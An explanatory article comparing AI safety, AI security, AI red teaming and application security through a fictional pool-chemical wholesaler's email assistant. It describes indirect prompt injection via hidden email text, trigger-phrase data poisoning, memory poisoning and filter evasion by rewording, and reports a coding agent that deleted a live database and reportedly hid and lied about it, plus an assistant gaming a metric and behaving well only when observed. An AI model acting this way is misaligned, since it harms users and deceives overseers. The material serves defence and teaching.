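# AI safety, AI security, AI red teaming and AI application security: how the fields differ and why their names are disputed

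## What safety, security and red teaming meant before AI

AI safety, AI security, AI red teaming and AI application security all aim to stop AI systems from causing harm or being harmed. Roughly, people in AI safety try to keep a system from hurting anyone, and people in AI security protect the system and its data from attackers. AI red teamers test a system by acting as its adversary, and people in AI application security look for exploitable flaws in software products built around an AI model. Researchers, companies and governments dispute all four descriptions and often use the same term for different work.

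Engineers had practised safety and security as separate professions for decades before anyone applied the words to AI. Each profession had its own methods, regulators and definition of failure.

### Safety engineering

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes safety engineering as the discipline of reducing the harm that engineered systems do. Its practitioners work on aircraft, reactors, railways and medical devices. Their analysis starts from the hazard, which *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) defines as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, a level crossing is in a hazardous state if its barrier stays up while a train approaches. Nobody dies unless a car is on the track, but the engineer's job is to prevent the hazardous state regardless.

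For each hazard, the engineer estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Zhao (2026) reports in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that ISO/IEC Guide 51, a document for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity, and safety as freedom from intolerable risk. A safe system in this sense still carries some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. British practice requires a system's risk to be "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". Menon and Vidalis point out that this rule leaves engineers some flexibility in how they reduce the risk.

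The usual sources of danger are worn parts, design mistakes, bad weather, confused operators and badly run organisations. Zhao adds foreseeable misuse. For example, a ladder manufacturer has to expect that some people will stand on the top step. The list ordinarily leaves out an opponent who studies the system to make it fail.

### Computer security

Computer security begins with that opponent. SEBoK's *System Security*, an article in a reference work on systems engineering, defines an asset as anything of value to somebody with a stake in the system. An adversary is a person or group that wants to steal, alter or disable the asset, and a vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can exploit. In a threat model, security specialists state what they are protecting, from whom, and what that adversary can do. Vulnerabilities take the place of hazards in a safety analysis. When engineers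 adapted one established method of hazard analysis to security, they kept its basic steps but looked for vulnerabilities instead of hazards in the first step.

Information security traditionally aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A hospital loses the confidentiality of its patient records when an outsider reads them. It loses their integrity when someone changes a blood type without authorization, and their availability when doctors cannot open the records.

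Application security is the branch of computer security that finds and prevents exploitable flaws in software products, such as banking apps and email programs. A penetration test is an agreed, bounded attempt to break into a system and list the flaws that allowed it. The term "red team" has military origins. A red team acts as a particular adversary and attacks an organisation to find out whether its people and defences would notice and stop a real attack.

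### Accident or malice, harm to the system or by it

Engineers from both professions often work on the same installation, where the terms "safety" and "security" cause confusion. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions and found that the meanings of the two words varied considerably with context. Their framework, named after the words system, environment, malicious and accidental, classifies risks by whether the cause is accidental or intentional, and by whether the harm falls on the system or the system harms the people and things around it.

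Burns, McDermid and Dobson were already writing about the relation between safety and security in 1992. Qi, Huang and colleagues cite that work in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) when they describe how a security failure can lead to a safety failure. An adversary compromises some property of a system, which then behaves abnormally and injures people or damages property nearby.

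A single railway can supply an example for each combination of answers.

| | Harm to the system | Harm by the system to its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental cause** | A flood ruins the railway's ticketing computers | Worn brakes fail and a train injures passengers |
| **Malicious cause** | An intruder copies the railway's customer records | An attacker disables the brakes over a network and a train injures passengers |

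Worn brakes are a safety problem and stolen records are a security problem, whether one sorts by cause or by harm. People misunderstand each other about the other two cases because the two methods give different answers. The sabotaged brakes are a security problem when sorted by cause but a safety problem when sorted by harm. The flooded computers are a safety problem by cause, since nobody attacked them, but a security problem by harm, since the railway has lost availability, one of the three properties that security specialists protect.

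Published definitions rely on different questions. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses and security as freedom from adversarial failures, so sabotaged brakes would fall under both. The wording of Guide 51 does not refer to cause. Zhao prefers a shorthand from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns what the system may do to its environment and security what the environment may do to the system. Zhao concedes that this is not a complete definition, and the table shows why, since the shorthand does not distinguish a flood from a burglar. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

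### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

The nuclear power sector has kept its safety and security communities apart for most of its history. *New Publication*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, describes the work of each. Nuclear safety covers proper operating conditions and the prevention of accidents, so that radiation does not harm workers, patients or the public. Nuclear security covers criminal or intentional unauthorised acts that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it. Both aim to protect people and the environment from radiation, but they address different causes of harm. The same release of radiation does the same harm whether an earthquake or sabotage causes it, but different specialists work to prevent each.

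Governments dealt with nuclear safety and nuclear security separately in negotiations and treaties, according to Qi and colleagues, and the laws, policies and information-sharing practices that followed also diverged. This was partly because American officials often found safety technology easier to share with other countries, since details of security arrangements could expose weaknesses in American systems. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) also each have a single word for both ideas, so the officials had to spell out which one they meant when their words were translated.

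The safety and security rules also developed at different times. Safety regulations for transporting radioactive material go back more than six decades, while comparable work on security is more recent, and regulators have typically developed the two sets of provisions independently, according to IAEA's *Managing the interface between safety and security for normal commercial shipments*. Different disasters drove the two efforts. The attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention to terrorism, although they were not aimed at nuclear plants. The Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 led operators to look again at earthquakes, floods and emergency equipment.

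Those two examples come from *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, published in April 2023, the first joint report by the IAEA's advisory group on security and its advisory group on safety. The groups recommend one integrated culture in place of two, and a long-term strategy for bringing the agency's safety and security standards, so far developed through two processes, into a common series. They also ask for a single glossary, because the agency's existing glossaries define the same terms differently, which hinders cooperation. The report carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of the agency or its member states.

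The agency's own, more modest principle requires organisations to design safety and security measures together so that neither compromises the other. It comes from a passage of the Fundamental Safety Principles that the IAEA quotes in its guidance. The principle is compatible with two separate rulebooks, and member states seem to want to keep both. At a 2025 meeting, members of the agency's nuclear security guidance committee agreed to maintain "separate but coordinated" frameworks, according to WNTI's *Chair’s report* (2025), a summary from a nuclear transport industry association. The meeting had 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations.

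Joint work does go on below that level. In 2024 the IAEA published *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces Between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security*, on how regulators should handle the places where safety and security meet in power plants. In 2022 it also proposed a guide that would belong to both its safety and security series. The guide is moving slowly. In February 2026 the German reactor safety organisation GRS still listed it at step 5 of a process that runs to step 12, in *Management of the interfaces between nuclear and radiation safety and nuclear security*.

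### Why the methods differ

The deeper difference between the two professions is how they reason about failure, and a common glossary would not remove it. Suppose a lift's controller misreads one command in a million, and the misreading makes the lift drop. If the lift handles 10,000 commands a day, an engineer can expect a fall about once every hundred days, decide that this is intolerable, and redesign the controller until the expected interval between falls is long enough. But if someone finds out which command causes the misreading and can send it, the lift will drop on every attempt. Qi and colleagues make the general point that an attacker who controls the route to a one-in-a-million accidental failure may be able to cause it every time.

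To compare the two calculations, let *x* be an input or a set of conditions, *p(x)* its probability in normal use, and *L(d, x)* the loss under design *d* when *x* occurs.

- Average case, typical of safety: choose *d* to make the sum of *p(x) × L(d, x)* over all *x* as small as possible.
- Worst case, typical of security: choose *d* to make the largest value of *L(d, x)*, over every *x* that the adversary can bring about, as small as possible.

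The probability *p(x)* appears only in the first line. In the lift example, the average loss is one millionth of a fall per command, and the worst-case loss is one fall. An attacker chooses the input, so the rarity of a harmful input in ordinary use offers no protection.

This changes what counts as evidence. Accidental faults tend to be fairly stable over time, so past failure rates are a reasonable guide to future ones, except for the occasional event nobody anticipated. Attackers change their methods when a defence goes up, so last year's rate of break-ins may be a poor guide to next year's. The standard for success changes too. A new brake that prevents nine failures in ten is a large improvement, but a lock that resists nine methods of picking is of little use against a burglar who knows the tenth. Security researchers therefore lose much of their confidence in a defence once a single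 attack gets past it.

Either habit of mind can lead to mistakes. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence attackers could bypass still made image recognition systems substantially more reliable on images with ordinary, accidental distortions. A specialist who cares only about determined attackers might discard that defence. The opposite mistake is to assume that a good safety process already covers attacks. American makers of medical devices had to follow risk management rules for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022.

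Safety and security measures sometimes conflict. Zhao gives the examples of remote diagnostic connections and emergency maintenance passwords, which help engineers keep a machine safe but also give an intruder another way in.

Safety and security differ in emphasis. Safety engineers also plan for extreme conditions, as the definition of a hazard and the work after Fukushima show. But security engineers plan for burglars and other attackers who, unlike a flood, deliberately look for the weakest point.

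### The AI terms

Several authors have proposed treating AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* raises the problem that many projects to prevent harm from AI do not use recognisable engineering methods. In AI, the word "safety" has also since come to cover much more than accidents.

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, it can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, so a thief who copies them can run the model. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running code.

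Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. As an example of misalignment without an attacker, Qi and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is an environment free of messes and which disables its own vision so that it won't find any. They also count refusing improper requests, such as requests for disinformation, as part of alignment.

Three other terms describe attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misread it, such as a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its developer's rules. Prompt injection is text that makes a product built on a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the product reads, such as an email, and the user may then be the victim. Qi and colleagues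 class all three as attacks on integrity because the attacker stops the system from performing its intended function properly. The attacker can do this without breaking into a computer or changing the system's code.

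## One email assistant examined by four teams

Suppose a wholesaler of swimming-pool chemicals buys an assistant that reads the company's email, searches its files and sends replies. Four teams then test the assistant. The whole example, including the tests, is fictional.

A small screening model discards mail that looks fraudulent. A language model handles the rest through connectors, software that lets it read the mailbox, search the file server and send mail. The vendor trained this language model further on three years of the wholesaler's correspondence so that its replies sound like the company's. The assistant keeps a memory, a file of notes about regular customers that it reads before each reply. Before the launch, the wholesaler asks the four teams to look for problems.

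### Application security

The application security team draws a map of the product, with a box for each component and an arrow wherever data moves. They colour an arrow red if it carries text from outside the company. For each component that a red arrow points to, they ask what hostile text could make it do.

They worry about the path from a stranger's email to the language model, whose output goes to connectors that can open files and send mail. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that this is dangerous because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one stream of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Nobody has a reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

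The team tests the path with an email that asks for a quotation. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. The assistant forwards them in 18 of 20 attempts. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. According to Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, it was also behind EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company has since fixed.

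Help Net Security also reports two rules of thumb for such products. The researcher Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, because a single injected prompt can make such an agent send secrets out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent any two of these without human approval, but requires a person in the loop for an agent with all three, such as the wholesaler's assistant.

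The team then checks permissions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, describes a very similar product, an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail but has a connector that can also send messages. In its scenario, a malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. OWASP suggests a connector that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. Limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

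The wholesaler can't remove the assistant's ability to send mail, because customers would get no replies. But the team can remove the connector's function for deleting mail, which the assistant doesn't need. The team also finds that the assistant searches the file server with an administrator's account, and switches it to the account of the employee whose mailbox it is handling. The file server then controls which documents the assistant may open, in line with OWASP's advice not to rely on a language model for authorization. Any existing errors in the employee's permissions still apply to the assistant. Microsoft warns that Copilot inherits its users' permissions, so an employee who changed departments and kept the old access may see the old department's data in the assistant's answers.

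Human approval is the remaining option, but people tend to approve what a confident assistant recommends. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements. A clerk who has to approve 500 replies a day will probably stop reading them, so the team requires approval only for attachments and for recipients the company has never written to.

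Finally, the team checks where the connectors came from. Help Net Security reports that someone published fifteen clean versions of a connector called postmark-mcp before adding one line of code that sent data out. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent products use to reach language models, was online for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads. The wholesaler's vendor installs updates automatically, so the team asks it to keep each package at a set version and review changes before accepting them.

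### The two OWASP lists

OWASP (2026) published its current list for applications built on language models in August 2026, with contributions from hundreds of security specialists. The table applies each entry to the wholesaler's assistant. The ranks for both years come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the changes by the security software company Invicti.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | How it could appear in the assistant |
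|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward contracts |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply to one customer contains another customer's prices |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The connector can delete mail, although the job doesn't require it |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An update to a connector contains malicious code |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker plants false correspondence in the training archive |
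| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A stranger sends thousands of long emails and runs up the bill for the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant gives a customer wrong storage advice |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A customer gets the assistant to reveal the largest discount it may offer |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index for searching files returns another department's documents |
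| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A web page runs code that the assistant wrote into a reply |

The list applies to a model used as a component of an application. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP's project leads refer readers to a separate list for agents once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call and memory it carries between sessions. The wholesaler's assistant searches files, keeps notes and sends mail, so the team needs both lists. If it just drafted text for an employee to copy, it would be only a component. The lists overlap, since the first includes excessive agency, which concerns a model's use of tools.

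OWASP (2025) released the list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, match most of its ten risks to real incidents. Several apply directly to the assistant:

- **Agent goal hijack:** an attacker replaces the assistant's task with another, as the hidden instruction did.
- **Tool misuse:** the assistant uses a permitted tool harmfully, for example by mailing a price list to every address it knows.
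- **Identity and privilege abuse:** the assistant acts with more authority than its task requires, as it did with the administrator's account.
- **Memory and context poisoning:** false notes about a customer change later replies.
- **Human-agent trust exploitation:** an employee approves a harmful message because the assistant presents it with confidence.

Supply chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution also appear on the list. Cascading failures and insecure communication between agents would matter more if the wholesaler's customers began using their own agents to place orders. The last entry, rogue agents, covers misalignment and concealment, which the safety team also studies. OWASP counts prompt injection as relevant to six of the ten entries.

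### AI security

The AI security team examines the models and the data behind them. To check that it has not missed a type of attack, the team uses a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The taxonomy, published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal, such as disrupting the system, making it produce wrong results or extracting private information. To plan each attack step by step, the team uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. A tactic is an aim, such as gaining access, and a technique is a way to achieve it.

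**Data poisoning** means planting material that changes what a model learns. The vendor retrains the model every three months on recent correspondence, so anyone who writes to the company can add to the training data. In a copy of the archive, the team plants 50 conversations in which the phrase "per our standing arrangement" comes before a 40% discount. It then retrains the model on that copy and compares the prices it quotes with and without the phrase. A large difference would mean that an outsider can train the assistant to give discounts in response to a secret phrase.

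The assistant's memory gives an attacker a faster route. Sotiropoulos observes that companies increasingly adapt agents by changing their memory instead of retraining them, which moves the risks of training from a controlled process into the running product. He cites an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later. The AI security team therefore also tries to insert a false note into the assistant's memory with a single email, which would take effect without retraining.

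**Evasion** means getting past a model with adversarial examples. The team takes 200 fraudulent emails that the screening model blocks and rewords each one up to 100 times, using the model's verdicts as a guide. If most of the 200 eventually get through, the model offers little protection against a patient attacker. Qi and colleagues report the same weakness in the filters that developers place around language models.

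**Extraction of training data** threatens confidentiality. A model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them. The team adds twenty made-up account numbers to the archive before a training run, then prompts the trained model in many ways to complete them. Each number the team recovers shows that a real customer's details could leak in the same way. Qi and colleagues also list inference attacks, in which an attacker deduces facts about the training data from the model's behaviour. For example, a competitor could find out whether a particular contract was in the archive without reading it.

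**Model theft** can happen when an intruder copies the weights from the vendor's server, or when a customer sends the assistant many questions and trains a copy on the answers. OWASP places the second kind under unbounded consumption because a missing limit on use makes it possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The remedy for this kind is a quota on each sender's requests.

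Both security teams study prompt injection but respond to it differently. AI security researchers try to train a model or build a filter that is harder to fool. The application security team assumes that an attacker will fool the model anyway and restricts what the model can do. The leaders of OWASP's 2026 list put the second approach bluntly: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The wholesaler has reason to want both, since permissions can stop the assistant from opening payroll files but can't stop it from quoting a false price if it is allowed to quote prices.

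### AI safety

The safety team asks how the assistant could hurt someone, whether or not anybody attacks it. The team works backwards from possible losses to their causes, as a safety engineer would.

One such loss is a customer breathing in chlorine gas. Some pool chlorine products release it on contact with acid, and customers often ask which products they can store together. The team takes 1,000 real questions, has a chemist write correct answers, and compares the assistant's replies with them. Suppose 990 are right, eight give wrong delivery dates and two recommend a dangerous storage arrangement. At that rate, an assistant that answers 500 such questions a day would give dangerous advice about once a day, despite being 99% accurate. The team therefore reports errors by severity as well as by number. It also repeats the test with unusual cases, such as questions in Portuguese or about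 products that the company renamed last month, because models often do worse on material unlike their training data.

The team also looks for **goals the developer did not intend**. The vendor tuned the assistant to increase the share of conversations that end after one reply. Both helpful and discouraging answers can end a conversation that quickly, so the team writes test cases that separate the two, such as a customer with a valid refund claim that would take three messages to settle. If the assistant tells this customer that claims rarely succeed, it is trying to end the conversation quickly instead of helping the customer, which was the vendor's purpose. The team runs each case again with a note that a supervisor will review the conversation, because an assistant that behaves well only when observed would pass most other tests.

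An incident involving Replit, which sells programming tools, shows why security specialists now take an interest in such behaviour. According to Sotiropoulos, a coding agent deleted a live database after inventing a maintenance task for itself. He reports that the chief executive said the agent "hid it and lied about it". Sotiropoulos lists the case under rogue agents, although his account includes no attacker, so this entry on a security list also covers agents that go wrong by themselves.

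**Dangerous capabilities** are abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a poison or breaking into computer networks. The large AI developer that built the underlying model is better placed to test for these than a pool supplier. Evaluators give the model tasks that normally require an expert, and may also compare how well people do with and without the model's help. They also need to test the model with its refusals switched off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The wholesaler's team reads the developer's results and asks what its own product adds, such as access to the formulas and supplier lists on the file server.

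A good result on these tests is weak evidence that a safeguard will withstand attacks. Qi and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge safety measures separately against ordinary use and against adversaries. They write that alignment training reduces accidental harm, even though jailbreaks easily get around it. The wholesaler therefore needs two figures for each safeguard, one from a sample of real questions and another from people trying to defeat it.

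### AI red teaming

The AI red team first chooses to imitate a rival wholesaler that has no account on the company's systems and wants the company's customer price list. The team and a manager then write the rules for a two-week exercise. The team may send email, make telephone calls and use anything on the public website, but it may not threaten staff or disrupt deliveries. A second manager can stop the exercise at any time. The staff do not know about the exercise, because their reactions are part of the test.

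The red team first sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and the screening model discards it. The fortieth rewording gets through. The assistant drafts a reply with the price list attached, but the new approval rule holds the message because it has an attachment. A red teamer then phones a sales clerk, says the order is urgent and asks her to release the quotation. She releases it, and nobody at the company notices for six days.

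The report describes each step, when it happened and who could have stopped it. The AI security team had already found that a patient attacker can get past the screen, and the application security team had relied on the approval rule to contain such an attack. The red team showed that an attacker could get past both the screen and the approval rule in one afternoon with an email and a phone call.

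The other three teams can also use red teaming. The AI security team did so on a small scale when it reworded fraudulent mail to get past the screen. A safety tester could play a hurried customer who keeps pressing for permission to store acid beside chlorine. Sotiropoulos recommends regular red teaming for problems including prompt injection, tampering with suppliers' components and rogue behaviour by agents. In this example, those three problems belong to three different teams.

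The choice of adversary is not always obvious. Qi and colleagues note that some people give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, as people did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A red team that imitates only professional thieves may miss what a bored employee would try. Red teaming is a job as well as a method, and Microsoft has an AI Red Team with its own researchers. Many organisations use the term more loosely, for almost any search for bad behaviour.

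### The same flaw, rated differently

Application security rates the hidden instruction as critical because it worked in 18 of 20 attempts. The safety team replays 10,000 old emails, finds no hidden instructions in any of them, and estimates that the flaw will cause almost no harm in ordinary use. Both results are correct, but averaging the two ratings would be meaningless because application security estimated the worst case and the safety team estimated the average case, as with the faulty lift.

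The ratings are reversed for the wrong storage advice. Application security puts it near the bottom of its report because an attacker gains nothing from it, while the safety team puts it at the top. OWASP found a similar disagreement over misinformation when it compiled its 2026 list. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP had collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, Invicti reports. The vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%, and misinformation finished seventh.

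Prompt injection had the opposite result. Voters ranked it first, but by incident count alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP attributes this to a "defence effect", in which companies work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but a shortage of attackers would produce the same low count. The data sources may also explain part of the gap. OWASP drew on databases of software vulnerabilities and a database of harm from AI, and a harm database can include wrong answers that nobody would report as a vulnerability.

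Jailbreaks cause a third disagreement. Suppose an employee persuades the assistant to explain how to build a bomb. Critics of jailbreak research argue that such instructions are naive and impractical, so the danger is small. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure even if the answer is useless. They expect the potential harm to grow as models become more powerful, and they want researchers to learn to protect guardrails before then. Their case is strongest if future models rely on similar guardrails, because a break in an old guardrail may reveal little about an entirely new one.

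The difference is harder to resolve because the teams score problems on separate scales. Security specialists often rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS. Help Net Security reported a score of 9.6 for a 2025 flaw that let attackers run their own code through software that connects models to tools. The wrong storage advice has no CVSS score unless someone decides that it is a vulnerability. A safety team would score it by likelihood and severity, so the wholesaler's managers would have to compare numbers from unrelated scales.

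### Training, jobs, funding and venues

The four teams would probably have different backgrounds. Qi and colleagues write that safety work often requires a sociotechnical perspective, meaning attention to how people and institutions use a system. Security work requires adversarial thinking, such as modelling possible attacks and building defences against attackers who adapt. Application security specialists can practise attacking agents on FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable application that OWASP provides.

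Job titles from 2025 and 2026 show how separate the fields have become as occupations. OWASP's announcement of its agentic list quotes the Adversarial AI Lead at NIST and a senior director for AI and security at Cisco. The board that reviewed the list included a Principal AI Security Research Lead from Microsoft's AI Red Team. This person has an AI security title but works on a red team, so a company can have a separate red team without treating red teaming as a separate profession.

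Companies and agencies also follow separate standards for safety and security. According to Qi and colleagues, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats safety and security as two characteristics of trustworthy AI, and refers readers to transport and healthcare for safety and to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security. OWASP's *1. General controls* explains that the international standard ISO 42001 covers managing responsible AI, much as ISO 27001 covers managing information security. Invicti lists nine frameworks to which OWASP has mapped its 2026 risks, including MITRE ATLAS and two NIST publications, so a company that already uses one of them can find the corresponding entries.

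Funders have separated the fields more strictly. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, from 2023, explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds US military research, paid for that work through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. A researcher who wanted to reduce wrong storage advice could have applied to the first programme, but one who wanted to protect the screening model from rewording would have needed the second.

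The venues overlap more. Members of OWASP's AI project attended Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences, in the summer of 2026, according to the project's chair. A founder of CAMLIS, a smaller conference on machine learning in information security, helped review the agentic list. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* advertises a summit on agent security in London in December 2026, and the previous year's summit brought together security researchers, red teamers and regulators. Safety and security researchers also both publish at machine learning conferences. One of these, ICLR, held a joint workshop on the two subjects in 2021, and the workshop's organisers noted that the communities had different perspectives and called for them to collaborate.

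The table compares the four fields as they would approach the wholesaler's assistant.

| Field | Question asked | Thing tested | Assumed adversary | Evidence of success | Usual output | Training | Publication venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Application security** | What can hostile text make the product do? | Data flows, connectors and permissions | An outsider who sends email, or an employee with too much access | A fooled model cannot open or send anything important | List of flaws with severity ratings and fixes | Software security and secure coding; practice applications such as FinBot | OWASP guides, Black Hat, DEF CON |
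| **AI security** | Can someone corrupt, deceive, copy or extract data from the models? | Models, training data and memory | An attacker who adapts to each defence | Attacks fail even when the attacker knows the defence | Threat model and measured success rates of attacks | Machine learning and adversarial thinking | CAMLIS, machine learning conferences |
| **AI safety** | Could the assistant hurt someone, even if nobody attacks it? | Advice, goals and capabilities | Often none; misuse in some tests | Harmful behaviour is rare enough, given its severity | Evaluation results and a judgement about acceptable risk | Machine learning and sociotechnical research | Machine learning conferences and workshops |
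| **AI red teaming** | Can this adversary reach this goal? | The whole product and the people around it | One that the team chooses in advance | Staff and defences notice and stop a realistic attack | Account of the attack, step by step, with recommendations | Security testing and AI research | Internal reports, security conferences and summits |

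## Three published attempts to draw the boundaries

The wholesaler's four teams already had job descriptions to work from, but in practice people have to agree on the descriptions first. Researchers have published several proposals, and three of them, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, sort the work differently: by the type of problem, by what needs protection, and by whether someone intended the harm.

### Thacker: security as the name for everything

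In October 2023, the security researcher Joseph Thacker defined seven terms in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*. He described four as already common and proposed the last three himself. The examples in the table apply his terms to the wholesaler's assistant.

| Term | Thacker's meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Everything below | All of the examples below |
| AI alignment | Preventing AI from killing us | None |
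| AI safety (trust and bias) | Preventing AI from saying harmful things, such as how to make bombs, or from being racist or promoting violence | An employee gets the assistant to explain how to build a bomb |
| AI red teaming | Testing models for safety | A tester tries to get the same explanation |
| AI application security | Preventing vulnerabilities in AI applications, which often arise when developers add functions to a model | A hidden instruction makes the assistant forward contracts |
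| AI model security | Preventing model theft, data poisoning and supply chain attacks | An outsider trains the assistant to give discounts in response to a secret phrase |
| AI project security | Preventing vulnerabilities in the frameworks and open-source projects that developers use to build or run AI | A bug in a library lets an attacker run code on the vendor's server |

Thacker's example of a project flaw is a bug in LangChain, a library for building products on language models. The bug allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run code on someone else's computer.

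Separating applications from projects is useful because different people have to fix the flaws. If the wholesaler's vendor gave a connector too much access, the vendor can correct that alone. But when the flaw is in a shared library, its maintainers have to write the fix, and every company that uses the library has to install it.

Some problems the wholesaler's teams found are hard to place in this scheme. The red team's attempt to steal the price list would not count as AI red teaming, because the team was not testing the model for harmful output. Rewording a fraudulent email until the screening model accepts it is an attack on a model, but it isn't theft, poisoning or a supply chain attack. An assistant that discourages valid refund claims is pursuing a goal its vendor did not intend, which many researchers would call misalignment. But it fits neither Thacker's AI safety nor his AI alignment,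 because it has said nothing racist or violent and does not threaten anyone's life.

Two of the new categories also overlap. The compromise of LiteLLM, the package that many agent products use, was a supply chain attack, which Thacker puts under model security, but LiteLLM is the kind of software he puts under project security. Thacker said his terms were not final and that he would try to update the post if usage changed.

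### Qi and colleagues: what each field protects

In their May 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues cite Thacker's post as a definition that makes safety part of security. They argue that people who manage AI risk should pursue the goals of both fields, whatever they call the fields, and they don't ask everyone to adopt a single definition. Their framework compares the fields on four dimensions.

One dimension is what each field protects. Safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, as is a chatbot unintentionally producing toxic text. An attacker recovering private records from a model's training data is a security failure, even if nobody is hurt.

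The fields also differ in their threat models. Security specialists assume an adversary, while safety specialists have mostly studied accidents. Qi and colleagues add that this difference is shrinking. An attacker can cause the same injuries that safety specialists try to prevent, so safety specialists increasingly have to consider attackers too.

The third dimension is problem framing, the contrast between average and worst cases in the lift example. The usual way of training a model to refuse requests addresses the average case. A developer collects a large set of forbidden requests, often from red teaming, and adjusts the model until it rarely answers them. This works well for requests that resemble those in the set, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't.

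Improving the worst case can also make the average case worse. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. Qi and colleagues report that this makes models harder to fool but often lowers their accuracy on ordinary inputs. A hospital that trained its diagnostic model this way might better protect it from sabotage but get more wrong diagnoses in everyday use.

The last dimension is governance and liability. In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and flight procedures, while security rules cover passenger screening and cockpit doors. The two sets of rules require different experts.

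For AI, the distinction may also affect who pays for an injury. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American court could hold a company liable if it released a model with no guardrails and the model caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately broke the guardrails, the attack might sever the legal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled practice for resisting such attacks. Qi and colleagues present this as a possibility in an unsettled area of law, and cite no judgment that decided the point.

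### When a broken guardrail produces harmless text

The framework explains why Qi and colleagues object when critics dismiss jailbreaks that produce useless bomb instructions. The developer intended the system to refuse certain requests, so a jailbreak damages the system's integrity and is a security failure regardless of what the system outputs. Similarly, a bank vault has failed if a burglar opens it, even if it is empty.

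Researchers can study attacks and defences without first deciding how dangerous each answer is. They can count how often an attack gets past a guardrail, change the guardrail and count again. A chemist can judge separately whether any of the answers would help someone make a weapon.

By the same reasoning, it is a security failure when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to swear, because that defeats a guardrail too. A company can use integrity to judge whether an attack succeeded, but it needs another measure to decide whether to fix the swearing or the bomb instructions first. Qi and colleagues accept that the harm from jailbroken models in 2024 was moderate.

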